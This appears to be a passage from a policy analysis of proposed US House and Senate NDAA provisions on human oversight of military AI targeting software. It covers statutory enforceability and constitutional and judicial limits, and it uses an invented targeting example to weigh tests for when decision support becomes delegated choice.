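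Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, introduced S. 4656, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), on 2 June. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) explains that under the bill, AI may support human judgment in high-consequence decisions but may not replace it. Those decisions include lethal targeting, and the bill expressly names "intelligence fusion or target recommendation". A senior official would have to approve such software in writing after tests and a legal review, and the department would normally have to notify Congress 15 days before first using it. Of the Senate bills, this one would have applied most directly to Maven. The committee did not adopt that approach or Gillibrand's limits on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

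Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, proposed a separate bill requiring appropriate human judgment and supervision. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Secretary would have to show "extraordinary circumstances" affecting national security to make an exception. The committee used a similar standard for human judgment but left out the exceptions process.

### How do the two chambers' approaches differ?

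| | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | Orders the Secretary to write a policy within a year | Puts duties into permanent law |
| Software covered | Operational planning, target development, weaponeering and engagement recommendations | Target validation, decisions to engage, target acquisition and engagement parameters |
| Human involvement | Preserves existing command responsibility but sets no minimum | Requires "appropriate" judgment for autonomous weapons and the ability to exercise ultimate responsibility |
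| Risk categories | The Secretary designs them | The law sets two levels |
| Approval | The Secretary decides who approves what | An under secretary or a designee reviews each system |
| Reports to Congress | At least twice a year until the end of 2032, listing decisions on systems | Once a year until January 2037, with few details specified |

The Senate version would be harder for the department to undo, because a Secretary could not repeal a statutory duty to keep targeting records. Under the House version, a Secretary who wanted few limits could meet the deadline with a weak policy. But the House version covers the work done before anyone validates a target, so a Secretary who took the task seriously could do more about planning software under it.

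Congress could also enact both the Senate and House provisions. The Senate's duties would then set minimum requirements for weapons and the last steps before a strike, and the House's policy would cover earlier planning. Negotiators would have to reconcile the two bills' risk categories, since the same tool could otherwise be low-risk under one and high-risk under the other.

### Does it protect civilians enough?

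Giovanni Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, welcomed the reviews and the incident repository on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Others doubt that the central standard means much. González, a critic, told Responsible Statecraft that leaving "appropriate" undefined in Slotkin's bill was a "loophole" likely to make it meaningless. Klare replied that the exceptions were very strict and that senior officials would have to justify them, but conceded that the department "will always find a way to get around Congress" if determined to. His defence does not apply to section 1647, which also leaves "appropriate" undefined but does not require officials to justify exceptions.

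The better defence of the Senate text is that its other duties do not depend on the word "appropriate". An investigator can check whether a record exists, or whether anyone tested a system, without first deciding how much judgment was appropriate.

Sarah Wilbanks and John Ramming Chappell compared five senators' bills for Just Security. They regard the bills as among the first serious attempts in Congress to put safeguards on military AI, but found gaps in protection for civilians. They also complained that the bills contained little about where human judgment matters most. The committee's list of four activities partly addresses this complaint because it includes validation, the last formal check on whether a target is what the record describes, but it omits the earlier work that produces the record.

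A later House bill by Representatives Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs would add a more concrete safeguard. Commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years, Axios reported. This could catch an AI system's own mistakes, but it might not have helped at Minab, where officers created the coordinates themselves. The non-AI source might also have been the same outdated database.

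### Would it slow the military down?

Bill Bender's worry about restrictions that outlast their usefulness applies more strongly to the Senate version than to the House version. The department can amend a policy in weeks, but Congress would have to pass another law to change the two risk levels or the reviews. Requiring a review before prototyping could also discourage small experiments, which are often the cheapest way to find out that a tool doesn't work.

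The committee made several allowances for speed. Low-risk systems get lighter testing, verified systems need no new review for three years, and similar variants need no separate review. Section 1647 also provides that nothing in it should be read as preventing the "rapid development and deployment" of AI in a crisis or war.

That clause could weaken the section during wars, when the military uses targeting software most heavily. Lawyers normally use such clauses to interpret unclear wording, so this one would probably not suspend the duties outright. But an official could rely on it without the senior approval and notice to Congress that a waiver under Directive 3000.09 requires.

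## What did the final defence bill keep, and how firmly could it bind the Pentagon?

On 8 December 2026, the House Armed Services Committee released the NDAA text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on. It is unconfirmed whether that text keeps, changes or drops the two committees' provisions on targeting software. Neither chamber had voted on the text by that evening, so any provisions it kept were not yet law.

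The bill is 4,110 pages long, and early coverage dealt with other subjects. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) was mainly about the Space Force's budget and a planned space academy. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page still had no summary of the compromise that day, only documents from the House's own bill.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has four sections in its procurement and research titles whose headings mention AI or autonomy. They cover autonomous defences against small drones (section 113), autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels (section 226), a pilot programme on data security for AI systems (section 234), and drone-centred reconnaissance formations (section 241). Judging by the headings, none of them regulates targeting software. This is weak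 evidence about the rest of the bill, because the committees had put their provisions on the subject in other titles, the House in Title XV and the Senate in Title XVI. Negotiators can also move a provision, for instance to Title X, which covers general matters.

None of the five main provisions has a confirmed outcome. A small edit to a provision could matter as much as its removal, so the table lists the wording to check in each.

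| Committee provision | What to check in the final text |
|---|---|
| House section 1524, on updating the policy | Whether it still names operational planning and target development, and still requires half-yearly reports |
| House section 1523, on new AI models within 30 days | Whether targeting tools need separate tests |
| Section 1501 of the House committee's draft, on AI incidents | Whether overreliance on AI still counts as an incident |
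| Senate section 1647, on human judgment and reviews | Whether it still has the exception for systems "that are not weapon systems" |
| Senate section 1653, on human responsibility | Whether its rules on automation bias extend beyond weapons |

### Votes and signature

The House Rules Committee planned to take up the bill on 9 December. Rogers introduced the compromise as a new bill, so both chambers have to approve it despite the July vote on the House's earlier version.

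Last year the negotiated text became law in ten days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, the text came out on 8 December 2025, the House passed it on 10 December by 312 votes to 112, and the Senate passed it a week later by 77 to 20. The President signed it on 18 December.

The route is less clear this year. Smith reports that the Senate wants to combine the NDAA with many other measures, including the next stopgap government funding law. The House put its own stopgap in a separate bill, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), which would extend funding from 11 December to 19 March 2027. If the chambers pass different packages, they will have to negotiate again, although they may have no reason to reopen the AI provisions.

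Party disputes that had little to do with AI nearly defeated the bill in the summer. Democrats in both chambers opposed it over the war with Iran, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). President Trump had also said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him the SAVE America Act, a voter eligibility bill that the House attached to its version of the defence bill. At least one other bill, the current stopgap, has become law since. None of the compromise's nine divisions is named after the voting bill, though the last, "Other Matters", could include it.

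If Congress does not finish before its term ends in early January, the bill dies and the next Congress has to start again. The President could also veto it. The Congressional Research Service lists six defence authorisations since fiscal year 1977 that became law despite a veto. In five of those years Congress passed a revised bill, and for fiscal year 2021 it overrode Trump's veto. A veto usually delays the NDAA but gives the President a chance to bargain over particular provisions.

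### What a statute changes

The department can rewrite Directive 3000.09 and waive the directive's senior review, but changing the directive cannot release the department from a duty that Congress has imposed by statute. Officials can waive such a duty only if Congress has given them that power.

The rules on interrogation are probably the closest precedent. In 2009 President Barack Obama issued an executive order limiting interrogators to the methods in an Army field manual. A later president could have revoked that order, but in the NDAA for fiscal year 2016 Congress wrote the limit into law for nearly all prisoners held in armed conflict. The Pentagon still writes the manual and can revise it, but it must publish changes 30 days before they take effect, and the methods may not involve the use or threat of force.

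The Senate committee's provision sets a minimum for autonomous weapons, although that minimum depends on the undefined word "appropriate". The House committee's provision on planning software has no comparable minimum.

The verb in each provision determines how much freedom the department keeps. The examples in the table come from the committee bills and may not be in the compromise.

| Typical wording | Example | Legal effect |
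|---|---|---|
| The Secretary "shall update" a policy | The House committee's policy on planning software | The department must produce a policy on the listed subjects by a date, but decides how strict it is |
| "It is the policy" of the department | The Senate committee's aim to "maximize uses" of AI | Officials can cite the aim, but it rarely creates a duty that anyone can enforce |
| The Secretary "shall ensure" a result | The Senate committee's rule on human judgment | The duty continues for as long as the law does |
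| The Secretary "may not" do something | The Senate committee's limit on AI in nuclear launch decisions | The act is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| No more than a set share of funds "until" a condition is met | The House bill's limit on travel money | Spending above that share is unlawful until the department complies |

Most of the NDAA's policy provisions stay in force after the year of the bill. Provisions outside title 10 bind the Defense Department as firmly as those inside it. Putting a rule in title 10 mainly makes it easier for officials to find and for later Congresses to amend.

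### What a duty to "update policy" compels

Congress often tells the Pentagon to write policy instead of setting it in law. The Institute for Law & AI counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in last year's NDAA. Many are meant to speed up adoption, while others require the Pentagon to write standards and frameworks. One provision creates a steering committee of senior officials to form policy on the risks and governance of advanced AI.

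If the House provision became law unchanged, a Secretary who issued no policy, or a policy that left out testing, would break it. But a Secretary who wrote that "a trained operator shall review each AI-generated nomination as circumstances permit" would probably meet the requirement on operator intervention, even if the rule led to little checking.

The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 2004, in a case about off-road vehicles on protected land in Utah. Environmental groups argued that a federal agency was failing in its duty to keep the land wild. The justices held unanimously that a court can order an agency to take a specific action the law requires, but can't supervise how well it pursues a broad goal. By that reasoning, a court might order the department to issue an overdue policy but would not tell it how many analysts must check a target.

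A missed deadline does not cancel the duty. It doesn't stop the military from using the software either, unless the law links the two.

The Secretary could also weaken the policy after issuing the first version. The House committee's text would require reports on the policy until the end of 2032, so abolishing it before then would be hard to defend. But the Secretary could lawfully replace a strict rule with a looser one on the same subject, and it would be up to Congress to notice the change in a report and object.

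### How the explanatory statement differs from law

Section 5 of the compromise text is headed "Joint explanatory statement". In this companion document, the negotiators go through the provisions and explain what they did with each one. In past years, negotiators have typically described a House section, noted whether the Senate had anything similar, and recorded whether the agreement included the section, included it with changes or left it out. The statement should therefore be the quickest way to find out what happened to the rules on targeting software.

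Congress votes on the bill but not on its explanatory statement. Legislators usually give such a statement some standing through a clause in the bill itself. Section 4 of the House's stopgap bill, for example, provides that an explanatory statement in the *Congressional Record*, the official account of debates, shall have the same effect on how officials carry out parts of the law "as if it were a joint explanatory statement of a committee of conference". A conference is a formal negotiation between the two chambers, which the armed services committees have mostly replaced with informal talks. Past NDAAs have used nearly the same wording.

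The formula gives the statement only the status of a conference statement. A court may use it to interpret an unclear phrase, but the statement can't create a duty that is missing from the statute. In 1993 the Supreme Court held that an agency had been free to end a health programme for disabled Native American children, even though committees had repeatedly supported the programme in their reports. Congress had never passed a law requiring the agency to run it.

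Negotiators often drop a section and use the explanatory statement to ask the department for a briefing on the same subject. If they did that with the rules on planning software, the department would probably still give the briefing, since the same committees decide on its budget requests every year, but it would have no legal duty to write a policy. The House committee's request for an evaluation of Project Thunderforge, the AI planning project the committee favours, is also not legally binding, because it is in the committee's report rather than the bill.

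### Can Congress tell the military how to choose targets?

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, raise and fund armies, and "make Rules for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". It also makes the President commander in chief, so a president who opposes a limit on targeting software can argue that Congress has interfered with command.

The Supreme Court has sided with Congress in some important cases. In 1799, during a naval conflict with France, Congress authorised the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. The President's orders also covered ships sailing from French ports. Captain George Little followed those orders and seized one, and in 1804 the Court held him personally liable for the damage. In 2006 the Court ruled that President George W. Bush's military commissions at Guantánamo Bay violated the code of military justice that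 Congress had enacted.

The President's side can also cite legal authority. In 1866 Chief Justice Salmon Chase accepted that Congress has wide powers over war, but he excluded laws that interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". Nobody has settled exactly where regulation ends and command begins. A law forbidding Central Command to bomb a particular radar on a particular day would almost certainly interfere with command. A law on how the department tests its software is well within Congress's power, because it is much like the rules on training and equipment that Congress has always made.

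Most of the committees' proposals are general rules of this kind, made before any battle. The House committee's policy duty is therefore very hard to attack on constitutional grounds. The Senate committee's duty to ensure human judgment comes closer to commanding forces, since it governs how people use a weapon in combat. But it resembles the interrogation law, which also sets rules in advance for how soldiers may carry out a task in war. The limit on AI in nuclear launch decisions would probably draw the strongest objection, because presidents closely guard their authority over those weapons. Congress could reply that the limit leaves the decision with the President and only prevents its transfer to a machine.

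A president's objection to part of a bill can have an effect even if no court upholds it. When signing a bill, a president can issue a signing statement that sets out how the administration will interpret parts of it. Because the President can't veto single sections, a statement lets him sign a bill of thousands of pages while disputing a few lines. In *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act* (Trump, 2025), the President objected to a section on the form of budget requests and promised to interpret it so that it would not impair "the President's ability to manage the executive branch".

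A signing statement doesn't change the law, and a later president can ignore the statement. But officials in the executive branch follow the President's reading of the law unless a court overrules it. If Trump objected to a rule on budget paperwork, he may well object to a rule on targeting. The Pentagon might then treat the targeting rule as advisory, and Congress might not find out until something went wrong.

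### How Congress can enforce the rules

Most enforcement would happen inside the Pentagon. Its lawyers review weapons and operations, contracting officers write legal requirements into contracts, and testers can refuse to sign off on a system. They generally treat a statute as binding without waiting for a judge. A programme manager who wants to skip a test can ask a superior to waive a directive, but asking a superior to ignore a statute is riskier for both. I expect these officials would be the main enforcers of a clear duty, such as one to keep targeting records.

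When that fails, the committees depend on information. Members could use the House committee's half-yearly reports to question officials at hearings, or subpoena documents. Relations were already strained before the compromise. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon.

Congress has more leverage when it withholds money. Last year's NDAA held back a quarter of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until the department gave the committees unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. Congress could do the same to obtain an overdue policy on targeting software. It could also bar the department from buying upgrades to the Maven Smart System until the policy existed, but that would hurt the analysts who rely on the system, and it might not win a majority during a war.

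Even a spending condition can fail to stop the Pentagon from acting. In May 2014 the Obama administration released five Taliban detainees from Guantánamo Bay in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, an American prisoner. The law required 30 days' notice to Congress and barred the Pentagon from spending money on a transfer without it. The Pentagon gave no notice, arguing that a delay would have endangered Bergdahl and interfered with the President's constitutional duties. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded that the Pentagon had broken the law, but by then the exchange was over, and no one faced charges. A commander who used an unapproved targeting tool in an emergency could make a similar argument.

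The Pentagon's inspector general investigates misconduct and waste inside the department. The office can expose a breach of a statute, as it did with the civilian harm programme, but it can only recommend a remedy. The Secretary of Defense may also block an investigation to protect operational plans or intelligence, but must tell Congress. An inquiry into targeting software would almost certainly involve both plans and intelligence. The office's independence is also in some doubt. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. A federal judge later ruled that he had dismissed them unlawfully but did not reinstate them.

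### The obstacle of classification

Secrecy weakens nearly all of these methods. A report on targeting software might describe how Maven ranks air defences or which decoys fool it, and the department has good reason to keep that from an enemy. The committees can receive such material in a classified annex, but their members can't discuss it freely in public, and few staff have both the clearance and the technical knowledge to check what officials tell them.

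The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel relied on that protection in 1971 when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. Few members have followed his example, partly because their chamber can punish them and they could lose access to later briefings.

Congress could reduce the problem by requiring an unclassified summary that gives the number of tools under review, the number that failed and the number of waivers. The public could use these figures to see whether the department was applying the rules at all, and an enemy would learn very little from them.

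### Why courts are unlikely to hear a case

Anyone who sues in federal court must show a concrete personal injury, which members of Congress usually can't do. In 1997 the Supreme Court found no such injury and dismissed a case by six current and former members, who had argued that a new law reduced the value of their votes. An advocacy group that only wants the department to obey the law would have the same difficulty.

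The family of someone killed in a strike has suffered an injury but faces other barriers. The main federal law on suing the government for negligence excludes claims over combat activities and claims over harm abroad. Another law lets people challenge federal agencies' decisions but excludes military authority "exercised in the field in time of war". The government can also ask a judge to keep secret evidence out of the case, and a claim about targeting software might be impossible to prove without it.

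Judges are also reluctant to second-guess a strike. In 1998 US cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that the Clinton administration had linked to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons. The owners denied any link and sued. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. dismissed the case because it raised a "political question", one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. In 2017 the same court dismissed a case about a drone strike in Yemen for the same reason. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required this but called congressional oversight "a joke" and asked who would check the executive if judges did not.

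A detailed statute could slightly improve a plaintiff's chances. Whether the department kept a record that Congress required is an ordinary legal question, and a judge can answer it without deciding whether the strike was wise. But the families in the Yemen case also relied on statutes, and they lost because the court would still have had to review the decision to attack.

Companies can get into court more easily, because losing a contract is a concrete injury that courts regularly handle. Anthropic's two lawsuits against the department both reached a ruling. If Congress required reviews of targeting software, a supplier whose product failed one might sue, and that lawsuit could well be the first case in which a judge interprets the new rules.

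## Where does decision support end and delegated choice begin?

A judge interpreting rules on targeting software might have to decide whether a program had advised an officer or had in effect chosen the target. The committees' bills don't settle how to tell the two apart, but a law could use one or more of five tests: who gives the final approval, whether the software materially influenced the decision, which step of the targeting cycle the software performs, whether the person had the means to decide otherwise, and how grave the consequences are. Different tests lead to different conclusions about the same system.

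### An invented targeting system

Suppose a US command is fighting an enemy army in a region with several towns. In one night its drones, satellites and radio receivers record 10,000 detections, such as a warm object the size of a truck or a burst of radio signals. An AI system then does four things:

- It compares the detections with profiles of military equipment, discards 9,600 and keeps 400 possible targets.
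- It scores the 400 against the commander's priorities and ranks the top 100.
- It matches an aircraft and a weapon to each of the 100, estimates the harm to civilians, and drops 40 that no available weapon can hit within the limits.
- It presents the remaining 60 to an officer, each with a picture, a weapon and a time of attack.

The officer has two hours to review the targets, or two minutes each, and approves 55 of them. Two other programs, which forecast the weather and schedule refuelling aircraft, supply data for matching weapons to targets.

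A person has looked at 0.6% of the detections. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because most of the rest were probably tractors, delivery vans and duplicates. The table shows which functions each test would cover.

| Function | Last approval | Material influence | Targeting step | Means to decide otherwise | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering 10,000 detections to 400 | No | Yes | House list yes, Senate list probably not | Yes, if nobody can see what it discarded | Yes, if it can mistake civilian objects for military ones |
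| Ranking 100 | No | Yes | House list yes, Senate list probably not | Yes, if the officer can't see what fell below the cut | Depends on the targets |
| Matching weapons | No | Yes | Both lists | Yes, if the officer sees only one option | Yes, near civilians |
| Presenting 60 | No | Yes | Both lists | Yes, if the officer lacks time or information | Yes |
| Weather and fuel programs | No | Yes | House list possibly, Senate list no | Rarely | Rarely |

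### The last approval

If the only legal test is who gives the last approval, the officer chose all 55 targets. The test would apply to the software only if it sent orders straight to the weapons. The US Patriot air defence system can work with or without an operator's approval. In manual mode an operator decides whether to engage, and in "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself.

A person's final approval can be a safeguard. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) points out that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something prevents it. If decision support software makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. A test based on this approval is also easy to apply, and it leaves a named person on the record.

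The test is too narrow for the hypothetical system, because the answer would be the same if the officer had approved everything with one click. Directive 3000.09 has the same gap, because a missile can count as semi-autonomous even if an operator only approved a target that software had found and ranked. The test is also too broad for some defensive weapons. A ship's automatic gun would count as taking over a human choice, even though nobody could have approved each shot in time.

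A person may also give the final approval before the system makes its last choice. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. According to Just Security, the drones also carried AI that could identify and prioritise targets, and could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal.

### What does it mean to "select" a target?

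The directive's categories depend on who selected the target, but "select" can mean at least three things: nominating a target, ranking it above others, or authorising an attack on it. In the invented case, the software nominated 400 objects and ranked 100 of them, and the officer authorised 55, so the software selected targets in the first two senses and the officer in the third.

Sari (2026) shows in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that military doctrine uses "selecting" for the whole process. Staff start with a large pool of candidate targets and narrow it repeatedly, using political, legal and practical criteria. The International Criminal Court has used the word more narrowly, for choosing the intended target of an attack.

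A UN group of government experts has struggled over whether its definition of lethal autonomous weapons should list "identify" separately from "select". Its 2019 conclusions referred to "identification, selection or engagement". In May 2025 the chair's draft dropped "identify", on the understanding that "select" already covered it. The December 2025 draft restored it, and the June 2026 draft describes systems that can "identify, select, and engage" a target.

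The "and" in that draft means that a system must do all three by itself to count. If selecting means giving final approval, one person rubber-stamping the machine's proposals would take the system outside the definition. Sari considers this a valid concern and proposes reading "select" broadly, to include identification and the choices that follow, and then asking which of those tasks people did and which they left to the machine. On that reading, the software in the invented case did most of the selecting, but it still wouldn't be an autonomous weapon because it can't attack anything.

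In the U.S. Senate, Adam Schiff's bill defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. Because of the "or", a literal reading includes a missile that only identifies its own target. But the bill also lists identifying potential targets among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do, so the same missile could fit both definitions. This overlap could determine whether the missile needs senior review, because the bill exempts semi-autonomous weapons only if they can't function as autonomous ones.

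Congress could avoid much of this ambiguity by not using the word "select". A law that applied to software that "nominates, ranks or proposes an attack on" a target would be longer but harder for an official to misread.

### Material influence

One way AI software can qualify under the U.S. House of Representatives draft is if its makers or users intend it to "materially influence" decisions about force. The most natural test of influence is whether the result would have been different without the software.

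All four functions of the invented system pass easily, since a different filter would have produced a different 400. Blanchard and Bruun similarly argue that software that prioritises targets affects what its users see and focus on.

But a weather forecast can also change which targets the officer sees. If it predicts low cloud at three in the morning, the system may rule out laser-guided bombs and remove every target that only those bombs could hit accurately enough. A late refuelling aircraft might put another dozen targets out of range. The House draft could apply to the forecasting or refuelling software if it used AI. Testing a forecast as if it nominated targets would leave fewer testers for the software that does nominate them.

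A narrower test could cover only software that assesses a particular target or recommends what to do about it. A forecast of cloud over a valley does neither, but a program that ranks trucks by importance is assessing them as targets. The fuel program is harder to classify. It supplies a fact if it only reports that no aircraft is available, but it ranks targets if it cancels the least important strike to save fuel.

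Material influence is also difficult to prove in a single case. An officer can claim they would have approved the target anyway, and nobody can repeat the decision under the same conditions without the software. Testers could give two teams the same 10,000 detections, let only one use the software, and compare their target lists. This would measure the software's average influence, but it could miss delegated choice. If the lists were nearly identical, the software would seem to have had little influence, even if the team using it had accepted every suggestion without checking it.

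### The step in the targeting cycle

A law can instead name the steps it covers, as both committees' bills do. Before buying a product, a programme manager can then usually tell whether the rules apply to it. That is a big advantage over measuring influence, which requires an experiment.

Which functions the law covers depends on the steps Congress lists. The House list would cover all four functions of the invented system. The Senate list would cover the final proposals and the work on weapons and timing, but probably not the filter or the ranking, which together removed 9,900 of the 10,000 detections.

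Blanchard and Bruun explain that a list focused on the attack itself fits this software poorly because autonomous weapons work only in the phase when forces carry out the mission, while decision support can be used throughout the cycle. But a list that starts earlier risks being too broad. "Operational planning", for example, could include the program that schedules refuelling aircraft.

The steps in the invented system are also unusually distinct. A real AI model might identify a truck in an image, rate its importance and propose a missile, all in one output. The official steps don't divide cleanly into collecting information and making choices either. Sari notes that target development involves both, while checking the quality of intelligence is neither. Congress could deal with this by applying the rules to any product that performs a listed step, whatever else it does.

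A list of steps also doesn't show how much risk is involved. Ranking 100 missile launchers in a desert is the same step as ranking 100 buildings in a city, but striking the buildings would usually endanger more civilians.

### The means to decide otherwise

An officer makes a real choice only if they could have chosen differently. That requires enough time and information, the authority to refuse, and at least one alternative.

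In the invented case, the officer can reject any of the 60 targets but may not be able to see the 340 others the software left out. Suppose two ammunition dumps are equally valuable to the enemy. One is in an empty field and ranks 104th because it is slightly further away. The other is beside a clinic and ranks 58th, with expected harm just inside the limit. The officer approves the dump beside the clinic without knowing about the one in the field.

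Software that discards possible targets before planners see them could create a legal problem as well as a practical one. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker who can choose between targets offering a similar military advantage to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its planners can still take this precaution if they can see the safer target. The software could help by keeping discarded targets searchable and by showing a safer alternative when it finds one.

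The means test covers cases that the last-approval test misses. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a support system can become a "de facto" autonomous weapon if its operator exercises only nominal oversight. Their example is Habsora, which Israel has used in Gaza. It reportedly leaves formal approval with a person but is geared towards moving quickly from recommendation to attack. They argue that the risk depends heavily on how a military organises permissions and checks around the software.

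The same program could therefore pass the test in one headquarters and fail it in another. The result could also change within one headquarters if the number of analysts sharing the work fell from four in January to one in March. An official would need to attach conditions to the approval, such as a maximum number of targets per officer per hour, because approving the product once wouldn't settle whether it passes. The command would need to stop using the software when it could no longer meet those conditions.

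Senator Schiff's bill comes close to this test. It says that testing "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject recommendations, but it does not require this. The bill's testing rules also cover only weapon systems, although its separate bans on certain uses of AI extend to operational planning. A law on planning software could require such tests.

The test of whether a person had the means to decide otherwise can be too broad in an emergency. A crew facing a salvo of missiles has almost no such means, and giving them more time could get them killed. The test also misses the officer who has an hour and a full file on each target but approves every target without reading the files, because that officer had every means to refuse.

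### The gravity of the consequences

A test based on how serious the harm could be would cover a filter that might mistake a school bus for a troop carrier, because that error can cause many deaths. It would also cover weapon matching near a town, since a heavier bomb might destroy the houses around the target. An error in the forecast would more often waste a mission than cause such harm.

How far the test extends depends on whether officials consider a tool's worst possible error or its typical one. Almost any tool can contribute to a disaster in the worst case, even a map with one wrong coordinate. But if officials look only at typical errors, they may ignore a rare mistake that kills a hundred people. They would need to consider both how bad an error could be and how likely someone is to catch it.

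The seriousness of a decision is also a poor guide to whether it was delegated. A commander who spends three weeks deciding whether to bomb a bridge makes a very serious decision without delegating it. Software that picks which empty supply trucks to attack in a desert may make the whole choice, even though the attack poses little risk to civilians.

A test based on consequences is more useful for deciding how strict the rules should be once another test has established that the law covers the software. The U.S. House of Representatives draft would use consequences this way, and Schiff's bill in the U.S. Senate does so more concretely. Under that bill, supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles are normally exempt from senior review, but they require it if the area of fire includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure.

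### Settings that decide later outcomes

Much of what the officer sees depends on choices other people made earlier. One is the confidence threshold, the score a detection must reach before the filter keeps it.

Suppose 350 of the 10,000 detections are real military targets. At the current threshold, the filter keeps 320 of them, along with 80 civilian or harmless objects, so a fifth of the 400 objects it keeps are wrong. If that share stays the same through the later stages, 12 of the 60 targets on the officer's screen are wrong. The officer rejected only five, so at least seven wrong targets went forward.

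With a stricter threshold, the filter might keep 260 real targets and 20 wrong ones. Only about 7% of the possible targets it kept would be wrong, or roughly four in a list of 60. But the command would miss 60 more real targets, some of which might fire on its troops the next day. Engineers can measure this trade-off, but they can't determine by measurement alone how much danger to civilians is acceptable.

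A safe setting can also become dangerous when the share of real targets falls, even if nobody changes the software. Suppose the enemy withdraws and leaves only 35 real targets among the next 10,000 detections. If the filter makes errors at the same rates as before, it will keep about 32 real targets and 83 wrong ones, so more than 70% of the possible targets it keeps will be wrong.

Target categories matter just as much. "Self-propelled artillery" is fairly specific, but "military vehicle" may include pickup trucks, which farmers also drive. Staff also choose the ranking weights. If they give extra points to targets that are easy to hit, fixed sites will rank higher, including some whose records may be years old.

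Blanchard and Bruun observe that both autonomous weapons and support software can move targeting decisions earlier, to the design stage. Sari gives two Israeli weapons as examples. Before anyone launches a Harpy drone, people decide that hostile radars are the target, build a library of their signals and set how certain a match must be. The drone then searches for a radar that fits. The SPICE-250 bomb can recognise types of target from images. Its manufacturer says that the user's policy should determine whether the bomb may attack something else if it can't find its assigned target. A change in that policy could therefore turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

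None of the five tests adequately covers the person who chose these settings. The last-approval test leaves that person out, and the means test applies to an officer who probably can't change the threshold and may not know what it is. A law could treat any significant change to a threshold, category or weight as a targeting decision, and require a named person's approval and a record of the reasons. The House draft's rule on material changes doesn't mention settings, although the enemy's withdrawal in the example would count as a change in operational context.

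### Can people delegate a legal judgment?

Lawyers have argued about delegation mainly in connection with autonomous weapons, and only part of that argument applies to planning software.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, holds in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". One reason is that an object's legal status can depend on subtle facts about its use. A warship is always a military objective, but a warehouse can become one and stop being one within days as its use changes.

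That paper explicitly excludes decision support systems, so it doesn't cover how much an officer may rely on one. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC has warned elsewhere that these systems may undermine the judgment that the law requires. It has also argued that software which influences how forces use weapons should have a legal review, as a new weapon does. Governments have not settled whether such software needs this review.

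The US Department of Defense's law of war manual, by contrast, states that the rules on distinction and proportionality impose duties on people, not weapons. A weapon doesn't have to be capable of legal judgment, provided the people using it can meet their own duties. Blanchard and Bruun cite a working paper on autonomy that the United States submitted to the UN group in 2019, together with British and ICRC documents, for the broadly accepted view that people may rely on automated tools to help make and carry out these judgments. They add that this reliance has limits, because people must retain agency over targeting decisions.

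Both sides therefore agree that people remain responsible and may use tools. They disagree about how much of the judgment a machine can supply before the person is no longer making it.

Sari argues that the ICRC's rule is too simple, because checking a target involves four tasks: collecting information, assessing how reliable it is, deciding whether this kind of object is a lawful target, and confirming that the particular object about to be attacked is one. A machine that matches a radar signal to a library of known signals has done part of this work, and it is hard to say which parts are technical and which are legal.

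The ICRC's position is hardest to defend on confirming the target. A commander who launches a drone to search for radars can't confirm a target, because the drone hasn't found one yet. Sari argues that if only people may confirm targets, no weapon that finds its own targets could be lawful, which the ICRC doesn't claim. Sari concludes that the law allows a machine to perform any of the four tasks if it can do so to the standard required of people.

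The ICRC answers that commanders must assess every possible strike in advance, which is realistic only under strict limits. A commander might manage this for a drone that searches for warship radars over open sea for 20 minutes, but it would be far harder over a city for a whole day. Sari's objection is still reasonable, because a commander who has carefully forecast all possible targets hasn't confirmed the actual one.

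Planning software avoids this difficulty because the 60 objects on the officer's screen exist, and the officer can look at each one before anybody fires. Sari's main reason for letting a machine finish the check is therefore much weaker here. The law also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Sari accepts that this calls for human checking where people can do it and would be more reliable than the machine. People usually have time to check fixed targets in a planned campaign. So even Sari's argument, which is fairly friendly to delegation, gives good reasons for a real human check on planning software.

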